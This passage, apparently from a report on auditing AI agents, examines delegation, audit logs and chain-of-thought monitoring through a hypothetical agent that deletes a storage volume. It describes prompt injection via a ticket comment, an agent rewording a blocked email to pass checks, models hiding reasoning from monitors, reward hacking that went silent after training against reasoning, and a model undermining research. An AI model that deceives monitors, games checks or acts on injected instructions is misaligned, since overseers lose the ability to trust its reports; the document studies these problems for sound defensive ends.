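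Intent-bound delegation limits an agent's permissions to fit a stated purpose. *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation's response to NIST's concept paper, proposes that a person declare what they want done and that the agent's authority last only for that task. The authorisation system checks requests against the declared purpose. Each step in the delegation chain is signed and can only narrow the permissions, and the chain leads back to a pseudonym for a real, unique person. According to the Foundation, the approach has shown near-perfect resistance to prompt injection on standard benchmarks, because a planted instruction cannot widen the permissions even if it influences the model.

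This helps less when the attacker's goal is close to the user's. If the attacker used the ticket comment to tell the agent to copy customer data to an outside server, a check against "cut storage spending" should block the request. If the attacker instead told it to delete vol-A, the request would pass the check, because the purpose allows that kind of action, and the signed record would show a deletion within Dana's declared intent.

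### The IETF draft on agent identity

Kasselman and colleagues' draft, written by six people from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, is the most developed attempt to combine these pieces. It defines an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) as the set of functions that establish what an agent is and what it may do, and builds it from existing standards where possible. The IETF's working group on identity for software workloads has since adopted the draft and may still change the details. The original draft's status page, updated on 9 September 2026, lists it as replaced by `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`.

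The July text, the last version before that replacement, requires audit logs that reveal tampering and sets a minimum content for each event. An entry for vol-A could meet the minimum like this:

| Required content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `storage-agent/4471` |
| Person or system that delegated the authority, if any | `dana` |
| Resource or tool | `shell` |
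| Action requested, and the authorisation decision | run command, allowed |
| Timestamp and correlation identifier | 14:32:06, `req-902` |
| Condition or risk state of the agent that influenced the decision | normal |
| Remedies or revocations, and their cause | none |

This entry does not mention vol-A. The draft's minimum includes the action but not its arguments, so an entry for a general-purpose tool such as a shell can leave out what the agent did. If the agent had used a tool called `delete_volume` and the log had named vol-A as the resource, the same rule would have produced a much more useful record.

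Arguments can contain sensitive data, which is a good reason not to log all of them. When an agent attempts an action that nobody has defined, Oswal and Cadeddu's system stores the parameter names but never their values, because nobody has decided which values are safe to keep. For a cloud action, though, a resource ID is usually harmless to log and often essential.

The minimum has no field for the purpose either. The draft calls the assigned task the agent's "mission" and notes that people typically express it in natural language, but it does not include the mission in the required audit fields, and it leaves the translation of a mission into permissions out of scope. The only causes that must be recorded are those of remedies and revocations. The draft also requires companies to keep enough records to reconstruct the agent's behaviour after the event, and the entry above would not be enough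 on its own.

The draft's rule on approvals is stricter. A confirmation in the agent's interface is not authorisation unless it is tied to a grant from the authorisation server. Suppose the agent asks Dana in its chat window whether to delete vol-A, and she clicks "yes". The harness displayed the question and recorded the answer, so a faulty or compromised harness could record a click that never happened. The authorisation server could, for example, send a notification to Dana's phone and wait for her approval there, which would give it a record outside the agent's control. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the notification protocol they suggest does not fit well with approvals in the middle of a task and may need further design work.

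The draft also forbids giving the model access to the agent's credentials. This rule is meant to stop prompt injection from exposing or misusing them, but it also protects the task number, because an agent that can read the harness's credentials from its shell may be able to start a new session under any name.

Two other drafts would each make it easier to find the right agent and the right person months later. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer, and gives every agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) gives the user a "person server", which manages the tools that an agent may call and provides an audit of their use.

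### A deletion with every approval in place

Suppose Dana's company has adopted all of this. Her signed request for task 88 is on file. The agent's token names both Dana and the agent, the grant covers unattached volumes in the test account, and Dana approved the deletion of vol-A on her phone at 14:31. The colleague can now establish that a person assigned the task, what it was, and that the deletion was within its limits. If the grant had excluded vol-A, or the approval had arrived at 14:33, the colleague could see that in the records too.

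They would be identical, though, whether the agent deleted vol-A because it was idle, because of the ticket comment or to get past an error. A grant limits what an agent may do, but an agent can take a permitted action while pursuing something other than its task. Dana's approval does not show the agent's reason either, because she probably relied on the agent's description of the volume. If the notification on her phone read "vol-A is idle. Delete it?", her approval is good evidence that she accepted that reason but no evidence that the agent was acting on it.

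## What a set of records can prove about an objective

Dana's company can establish that she authorised the deletion of vol-A without knowing why the agent made the call. More logging would answer some, but not all, of the remaining questions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a way to work out in advance which questions more logging would answer, by starting from the claim someone wants to check and asking which records could settle it. The theory is about whether an agent's actions complied with a policy, but its central argument also applies to the agent's reasons.

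### Claims that records can settle

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four elements: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the decision rule for reaching a verdict from the evidence. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of the four elements, so it isn't auditable, whatever the logs contain. Zhao adapts these requirements from professional auditing, where an accountant checks for suitable criteria and obtainable evidence before accepting the work.

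In Zhao's invented example, a firm whose agent emails documents states that "a person approves every external email". This statement doesn't specify a policy, period or record. The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, approved by a signed-in person before the email is sent. This claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch. To check it, the auditor has the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the log of the mail gateway that all external email must pass through.

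The auditor can reach one of three verdicts on the claim. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one covered action broke the policy. It is *supported* if every covered action complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's configuration includes an approval step | Undecidable for March, because a configuration contains no sent emails |
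| Email tx-19: all three logs agree, and a person approved the grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied |
| Email tx-23: a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the complete grant log has no matching grant | Violation, so the March claim is contradicted |
| Email tx-31: the agent's log names no grant, and the server lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
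| The gateway has four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log has three | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the same account |

Reporting tx-31 as a violation would be a mistake, because a grant missing from the surviving records may still have existed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same research group, proves a related result about log formats. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains.

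### Two histories with the same records

Zhao's proofs assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may leave out actions but never invents them. They also assume that independent writers, such as the mail gateway, are outside the audited party's control and accurately record whatever passes through them. A *world* is one possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

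The main lemma is that if a sound rule reads exactly the same records in two worlds, and the claim is true in only one of them, the rule must return "undecidable" in both.

The rule uses only the records, which are the same in both worlds, so it gives the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true, so the only correct verdict is "undecidable".

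Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, each with a valid grant. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The agent's log is the same in both cases, but the gateway's log has an extra entry if the third email was sent. If the grant log is complete and contains no grant for that email, the records contradict the claim that every email had a grant.

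Three conditions follow from the lemma, and each is necessary before anyone can call a claim like this supported.

The records need **independent coverage**, which means that something outside the audited party's control must rule out an unrecorded violation. Without it, for any world where the claim is true, there is another with an added forbidden action that the audited party leaves out of the records. The records are the same in both worlds, but the claim is false in the second, so the lemma applies. Dana's company has good coverage of deletions, because AWS writes CloudTrail and the agent can delete a volume only through AWS. Its coverage is worse for whatever the agent does on the harness's own server.

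**Authorisation bound to arguments.** If the policy requires a person to approve each action and the details that determine its effect, an independent record must contain both the approval and those details. Suppose the grant log records that Dana approved "delete volume" at 14:31 but doesn't name the volume. The entry would be the same whether she approved deleting vol-A or vol-B. P-7 applies the same principle as the AIMS draft, under which a click in the agent's own chat window doesn't count as approval.

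In a hash chain, each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain if an outside party holds a copy of an earlier hash. Signatures offer similar protection. But both still verify if an action never entered the log, so neither proves that the log is complete. Tests of self-written logs have also found this weakness.

The claim is easier to refute than to support because it is about *every* action. The email tx-23 alone contradicts it, even if the firm has lost the records of a hundred others. To support the claim, the auditor has to account for all of them. Refuting it can still require one complete log. Tx-23 is a violation because it had no grant, so the auditor has to know that the grant log would have shown one if it existed.

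Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee support, and Zhao has not tested the method on a running agent. The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is also generous, because a faulty harness could log a deletion that never happened. The lemma would still hold without this assumption, but the auditor could no longer use the agent's own entry to prove that a forbidden action took place, and would need CloudTrail or a similar log.

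### The three explanations of vol-A as three worlds

Zhao notes that even a full set of records would not reveal what the person who approved an email intended, but does not apply the lemma to the agent's own reasons. Doing so extends the paper only slightly, since the proof works for any claim that could be true or false. The claim "the agent deleted vol-A because it was idle" is true in a world where idleness led to the deletion, and false in worlds where the ticket comment or the error did. All three worlds can have the same CloudTrail event, grant and approval on Dana's phone, so a sound rule that uses only these records must return "undecidable".

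The full context can rule out the ticket explanation if the comment never reached the model. To show that it didn't, the investigator needs a complete record of the input, including any memory or compacted history, as the coverage condition requires. Bedrock's log of model calls can help meet this condition because AWS writes the log, provided the team running the agent cannot edit or delete the stored copy.

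If the comment is in the context, at least two possibilities remain. It may have made the model more likely to delete vol-A, or it may have made no difference. The input and output are identical in both cases, so reading them more closely can't show which is true. But the lemma limits only what an investigator can learn by reading. Someone with access to the same model can also run it again without the comment.

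The model's stated rationale doesn't remove the ambiguity either, because "vol-A is idle" could appear in the trace in both worlds. Brandes (2026) makes the same point in *Record Sufficiency* about records of institutional decisions, such as approving an image for publication. A procedure that reads only the record gives the same answer for a true record as for a false one of the same form. As an example, Brandes constructs a false record that passes every automated check and gives a reader everything needed to understand and challenge the decision.

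Brandes also wants the decision-maker to write the record at the time of the decision, because a reader can't tell a later account from a rationalisation. US courts similarly judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. For vol-A, a reason the agent wrote before the tool call is therefore better evidence than one it gives the next morning, although the earlier reason may still be wrong.

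Privacy researchers found a similar limit 15 years earlier. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) discusses HIPAA, the US rules that let hospital staff use medical records only for certain purposes, such as treatment. In one example, a physician sends a patient's X-ray for further tests to a private practice that the physician also owns, so the purpose could be treatment or profit.

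Their auditor models the physician's choices as a Markov decision process. This is a list of possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and a score for how well each action serves a given purpose. Scores that arrive later count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The auditor then compares two sets:

- *L*, the behaviours that could have produced the log
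- *T*, the behaviours possible for someone who plans as well as possible for treatment and takes no redundant steps

If *L* and *T* do not overlap, the physician was not acting only for treatment. In the example, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. If the physician still sends such an X-ray to the practice, the diagnosis, which scores 12, arrives one step later and is worth 12γ² instead of 12γ. An optimal plan for treatment would not include that step, so the log shows a violation.

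In the other 10% of cases, the physician needs the extra test to reach a diagnosis. Everything in *L* is then also in *T*, but this doesn't prove the purpose was treatment, because a physician who wanted the fee could have taken the same actions. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with a purpose rule from a log.

The same test could count against the cost explanation for vol-A if, for instance, the volume was free to keep. The evidence would be weaker than in the hospital, though, because the method assumes that the person being audited plans well, and a language model can take a pointless step while still working on its task.

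### Having a reason and acting because of it

Suppose the investigator has the complete context, and it contains a report that vol-A was idle, the ticket comment, and an error message naming vol-A. Each of these could make sense of the deletion, but the context doesn't show which one the agent acted on. "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 essay by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, discusses the difference between having a reason for an action and acting for that reason (reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson, 2001).

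Davidson observes that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut, and he also wants a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus can supply. Either desire would give him a reason to go, but he goes because he wants the haircut.

For Davidson, a reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. A man who exercises may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help, but he could still be exercising for another reason. Davidson holds that he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight only if that desire and belief caused him to exercise. His main argument is that no rival theory explains the difference between having a reason for an action and acting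 for that reason.

The records of vol-A show that the agent deleted the volume, that its context listed the volume as idle, that a comment contained a request to delete it, and that an error message mentioned it. None of them establishes why the agent deleted it. Davidson's distinction between having a reason for an action and acting because of that reason is useful here even if language models don't have desires and beliefs in his sense, because a model can receive several inputs that favour the same output without all of them contributing to it.

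Finding a cause may not be enough, as Davidson himself recognised. In one of his examples, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. Similarly, the ticket comment might make the model more likely to write "vol-A" in a command simply because the name appeared again, without the model treating the comment as an instruction. Removing the comment could prevent the deletion in either case, so an experiment that found this effect would show that the comment mattered, but not whether the model had treated it as an instruction.

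Some philosophers reject Davidson's appeal to causes. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, distinguishes how we find out which reason someone acted on from what makes it the reason. Queloz draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer both questions without causes, by looking for the reason that makes the most sense of the person's wider behaviour. The evidence includes what they said and did before and after, what had mattered to them in similar situations, and what is in character for them.

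Wittgenstein imagined walking by a river with a student, Taylor, who stretches out his arm and knocks him into the water. Taylor might have been pointing at something, or he might unconsciously hate Wittgenstein. We would say he was pointing if there was a church steeple in view, he had never been unfriendly, and people knew him to be truthful. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, finds a related answer in the philosopher G. H. von Wright, who held that the reason has to fit both the agent's self-understanding and their character and biography.

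If this reply is right, the investigator should look beyond the records of one deletion to the agent's other runs. If the agent deleted whichever volume an error named across fifty runs, whether or not the volume was idle, that would favour the error explanation without anyone having to look inside the model. But this approach works less well for agents than for people. Wittgenstein gives special weight to what people say their reasons are, and we don't yet have grounds to give a model's stated rationale the same weight. A person's character is also fairly stable, whereas the same model can behave differently under new instructions or in another harness, so the runs need similar setups. Even then, the deletion at 14:32:07 might have been an exception.

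Other critics of Davidson look at what the person would have done if circumstances had been different. Mary has two possible reasons to eat asparagus: it is healthy and it is delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it were unhealthy, she ate it for her health. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation* describes a similar test for goals by the philosopher Scott Sehon, which is that the person would have behaved differently if the goal had required it. For vol-A, the investigator might ask whether the agent would have deleted vol-B if the error had named vol-B, but that can't be answered from a log of what did happen.

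### Checking the action instead of the reason

Dana's company could decide that it doesn't need to know the operational objective. It could instead write down what the agent may do and check every call against those rules.

For many risks this is enough. Suppose the agent may delete a volume only if no server is using it, someone has made a backup that day and a grant names the volume. A program can check each condition before the call, and an auditor can check it afterwards. If the agent complied, the colleague could restore vol-A in minutes, whatever the agent's reason for deleting it. Tschantz and colleagues similarly say that if their physician's behaviour fits the permitted purpose, the physician is at worst doing the right things for the wrong reasons.

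The approach fails when the rule itself is about purpose, as in HIPAA. European Union law also requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not process it in ways incompatible with them. Some systems try to enforce such rules by assigning a purpose to each role, but Tschantz and colleagues point out that a person in the right role can still use the data for something else. An agent whose role exists to cut storage costs can do the same.

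Checks on single actions can also miss what a sequence of actions reveals. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email and is blocked by a policy check. It changes the content, tries again and gets a person's approval. The sent email complies with the policy, so an auditor who can't see the blocked attempt can't tell this run from one without problems. Logging the attempt would let the auditor tell them apart, but not whether the agent rewrote the email to comply with the policy or to get around it.

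The hardest case is a permitted action done for a bad reason. Suppose company policy lets the agent delete any unattached volume in the test account, and the agent deletes vol-A to clear an error, which passes every check. A week later, another error names a volume that is unattached only because an engineer is moving it to a new server. The policy has no exception for this case, so whether the agent deletes the volume depends on how it responds to errors. An agent that had deleted vol-A because it misjudged which volumes were idle might leave this one alone.

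The company could close the gap by forbidding the agent to delete any volume named in a recent error. This would also block some deletions of volumes that really were idle, which may be acceptable. But nobody would think to write the rule unless they already suspected that the agent deletes volumes to clear errors.

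## Experiments on whether written reasoning explains the action

If an agent habitually deletes volumes to clear errors, its reasoning trace is the first place to look for evidence of this. A line at 14:32:04 such as "vol-A is blocking the cleanup, so I'll delete it" would be the closest thing in the records to a stated objective. Researchers test how far such a line can be trusted by adding a known influence to the model's input and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

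### How a hint test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used 498 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with no hint. Say it picks B.
2. The researcher chooses a wrong answer at random, say C, and asks the same question again with a hint that points to C.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint counts as having influenced it. If it stays with B or moves to D, the case drops out.
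4. For the influenced cases only, another model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. This test has an advantage over reading an ordinary trace because the researcher already knows what changed between the two runs.

The approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young, they added biasing features to prompts, such as example answers that followed a positional pattern, and found that models followed the bias without mentioning it in their explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. They reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in the prompt in 25% of the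 cases where it had used the hint, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead of recording that they had used the hint. This is worse for an investigator than an omission, because the trace contains a complete and plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

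Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict its rate. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint tells the model | Influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges it |
|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
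| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged suspicious hints more often than ordinary social ones. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave similarly, a colleague's well-meant comment about vol-A is less likely to appear in the trace than an obviously malicious one.

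### What the rates leave open

Measured faithfulness rates depend too much on the method to give one number by which to discount a trace. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, and suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates also depend on the judge. On the same cases, Claude Sonnet 4 rated 69.7% of the traces faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and three other models rated 82.6% faithful. For Qwen3.5-27B's traces alone, the two figures were 68.3% and 98.9%.

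A trace can also be informative without naming the hint. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Suppose a ticket comment reads "vol-A is left over from the March migration". The agent might look up the migration, confirm that nothing uses the volume, and write only "vol-A is idle". The trace would omit the comment but still report something true about why the agent deleted the volume.

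Another problem is that models can give different answers to the same input, so a model that switches from B to C after a hint might have switched anyway. For this reason, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) criticizes tests that check only whether the target answer appeared. A monitor can score better on these tests without getting better at detecting answers that the hint caused.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. Suppose researchers run the vol-A task 100 times with the ticket comment and 100 times without it. The agent deletes vol-A in 80 of the runs with the comment and 20 of the runs without. Up to 20 of the 80 deletions might have happened anyway, so the comment accounts for at least 60, or three quarters. Now a monitor (here another model) reads the traces of the 80 deletions and attributes 48 of them to the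 comment:

score = (48/80) ÷ (60/80) = 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8

The score has a maximum of 1. It is fairer than a raw rate because it doesn't require the monitor to blame the comment for deletions that would have happened anyway. But it describes the 80 runs as a group, so it can't show whether the deletion at 14:32:07 is one of the 60 or the 20.

Hint tests are artificial because ordinary prompts don't contain planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with no hints added. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifies each answer with a different argument. Reasoning models did better than other models but still showed such inconsistencies.

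### From mentioning a cue to predicting behaviour

An investigator can use a trace that omits some influences, as long as it contains enough to work out what mattered. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) tests this weaker property, which it calls monitorability, by measuring how well a separate monitor can infer something about the model's behaviour from its reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reuses six of the tests on 12 models and describes three types of test.

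Intervention tests extend the hint design. Researchers run the questions with and without an outside influence, and the monitor must detect the influence in the reasoning. Process tests check whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve the task, such as the theorems in an annotated physics solution. In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts a property of the final response without seeing it. For vol-A, the monitor would respectively have to detect the influence of the ticket comment, find the step where the agent checked whether a server was using the volume, and predict from the reasoning alone that the agent was about to delete something without a backup.

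The outcome tests score a monitor by the geometric mean of its true positive rate (how often it flags a property that is present) and its true negative rate (how often it doesn't flag one that is absent). A monitor that flags everything has rates of 1 and 0, so it scores 0. One with rates of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The true negative rate matters for investigators too, because someone who sees a hidden motive in every trace will catch all the real ones but won't know which they are.

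Reading an agent's reasoning often helps explain its actions. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that on coding tasks, a monitor that read the agent's reasoning could be far more effective at catching the agent exploiting flaws in its tests than a monitor given only the agent's actions and outputs. The monitor could even be a weaker model than the agent.

But reasoning can also mislead the reader. In a security simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. According to Exame, it missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation for the model doesn't include a reason for the worse result or the number of records compared, so the exact figures may not mean much. The reasoning may have made the violations sound justified.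 Someone investigating vol-A could guard against this by writing down what they conclude from the actions before opening the trace.

### When the influence arrives through a tool

In most hint tests, the hint is in the user's message. The ticket comment and the error about vol-A would both have reached the agent through tool results, which seems to make a considerable difference.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 open-weight models questions that invite an opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The input also contained a cue about the user's views. The cue appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. Each form had the same wording in both places. The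 researchers kept only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue.

They then took the answers that followed the cue and measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. This is stricter than checking for a mention, because a trace can mention a preference without recording the decision to follow it. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

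The share of all cued cases in which the answer follows the cue silently is:

silent adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − recorded-decision rate)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model follows the cue half the time, whether it appears in a user message or a tool result. When the model follows the cue, it records this in its written reasoning 80% of the time for user messages and 30% of the time for tool results. The rate of silent adoption, where the model follows the cue without recording it, is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% for user messages and 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% for tool results. A company that had tested its agent only with cues in user messages would greatly overestimate how often its traces reveal the influence of cues in tool results.

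Instructions didn't reliably fix this. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15 models, but for Qwen 3.5 it narrowed mostly because silent adoption rose for user messages. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

The results suggest that the vol-A trace could be biased towards the cost explanation even when one of the others is correct, because the instruction to cut costs came from Dana's message, whereas the ticket comment and the error came from tools. This evidence is indirect, since Gema and colleagues didn't test cloud agents. They wrote the tool call themselves, and the models gave opinions instead of deleting anything.

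*From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness in synthetic workplaces and found that agents may act even when researchers withhold the evidence that should decide the action. A requester's conflicting claim affected the agents more than missing evidence did. If the agent wrote "no server is using this volume" in the vol-A trace, the investigator should look for the tool result that established it. Finding that result would show that the agent had support for the deletion, but not that it relied on that support.

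*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in a simulated social setting generally carried out the decisions they stated, but that those decisions often didn't follow from the reasoning before them. This suggests that a statement like "I will delete vol-A" predicts the agent's next tool call more reliably than the analysis before it explains the decision.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested whether a model's final output depended on an intermediate step, and found that it did not fully do so when the model did everything within its own text. Moving the step into a tool call nearly eliminated this gap across eight models and four datasets. Dana's company could apply this by making the agent call a `check_idle` tool before any deletion. That would leave a clear record of the check, and the agent's decision would probably follow the result more closely. It wouldn't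 reveal why the agent chose to check vol-A and not some other volume.

### When the task needs the reasoning

The hint tests may understate how well written reasoning explains a model's actions, because a model can follow a hint such as "The answer is C" without much thinking. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that harder tasks are different because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. On a sufficiently long problem, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. If the model can't do the task without these written steps, they have to contain much of the reasoning the task requires.

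Experiments at Google DeepMind support the argument. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, summarises them as showing that reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, credit their DeepMind team with moving the field away from the belief that written reasoning is often unfaithful.

Most models also seem bad at disguising their reasoning. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports on a study by OpenAI and several universities, in which researchers told 13 models to change how they reasoned while solving a problem, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not in that study, has much stronger control over its reasoning.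 Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The necessity argument would predict this loss of performance.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) replies that a model's need for its written reasoning doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work. It accepts that a trace can't include every detail of the computation, and requires only that a monitor be able to tell whether a given factor was among the key ones. It extends OpenAI's intervention score to count only cases where the model needed its reasoning to reach the answer, and still finds failures. Similarly, an agent's written steps may be essential for finding the idle volumes but omit the comment that made the agent start with vol-A.

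How much of this applies to vol-A depends on what the agent had to work out. The necessity argument is strongest for the cost explanation, because comparing 300 volumes with the servers, backups and snapshots that use them takes many steps, and a trace of that work is likely to be informative. It is weakest for the error explanation, because the agent could go straight from an error message naming the volume to the command that deleted it.

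Agents may also need written steps for fewer tasks. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Reasoning done that way would not appear in the agent's trace.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

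Training can change what a model writes more than what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes an example. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, gives the details of this run, which was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the traces would have concluded that the penalty was working.

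As a rough calculation, 100 hacks at the start would include about 11 silent ones. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, the 126 at the end would include about 46 silent ones, roughly four times as many, even though the traces appeared to improve.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But this is only one small run and one comparison, so the percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models.

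Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its reasoning monitors, but such training can also happen by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such incidents can make intentional misbehaviour look like a mistake, because the misleading reasoning contains no sign of intent. For example, the agent's trace could suggest that it misjudged whether vol-A was idle when it was in fact clearing an error. A customer can't detect this from the trace and usually doesn't know how the provider trained the model.

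*Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a blog post on the model's April 2026 system card, describes a case Anthropic found in which the model's internal activity contained thoughts about what a grader was likely to check, but its written reasoning did not. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic also had the model continue runs that already included small actions undermining research. A late version kept undermining the research in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did, its outputs were much more likely than Opus 4.6's to conflict with its reasoning.

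### What a customer can log

The experiments by Young and by Gema and colleagues used open-weight models whose reasoning the researchers could read. Many companies use commercial models that don't release the whole trace. What Dana's company could save depends on the provider:

| Model | What the customer can read | What the customer can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the company's own servers | The full reasoning, if the harness saves it | Nothing that the model wrote |
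| OpenAI, through Codex | A summary | The full reasoning, which arrives encrypted |
| Google Gemini | A summary | The full reasoning, which arrives encrypted when the model calls a tool |
| Anthropic Claude 4, at its 2025 release | The full reasoning in most cases, a summary of longer reasoning | The original text behind those summaries |

Google calls its encrypted block a "thought signature", and the harness may need to send these blocks back to the model in later calls. In the forum post *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a developer complains that the block and a much poorer summary replaced the detailed reasoning that customers used to see. Google Cloud also lets customers set how much a model thinks, and recommends the highest level for complex tasks such as running tools in several steps. The log should include this setting, because a short trace may only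 mean that someone chose a low level.

Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that a smaller model summarised Claude 4's reasoning when it was long, which happened in only around 5% of cases. Providers change this practice from one model to the next, so a company should check what its own harness receives before an incident occurs.

Providers withhold reasoning for two main reasons. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it said it didn't want to show the model's thoughts directly to users because it wanted the model to express them freely, without training them to comply with company policies (quoted in the blog post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*). Google's experience with the penalty gives this argument some support. The second reason is commercial, since a competitor can use the reasoning to train its own model. Android Authority's *Can you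 clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026) reports a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning.

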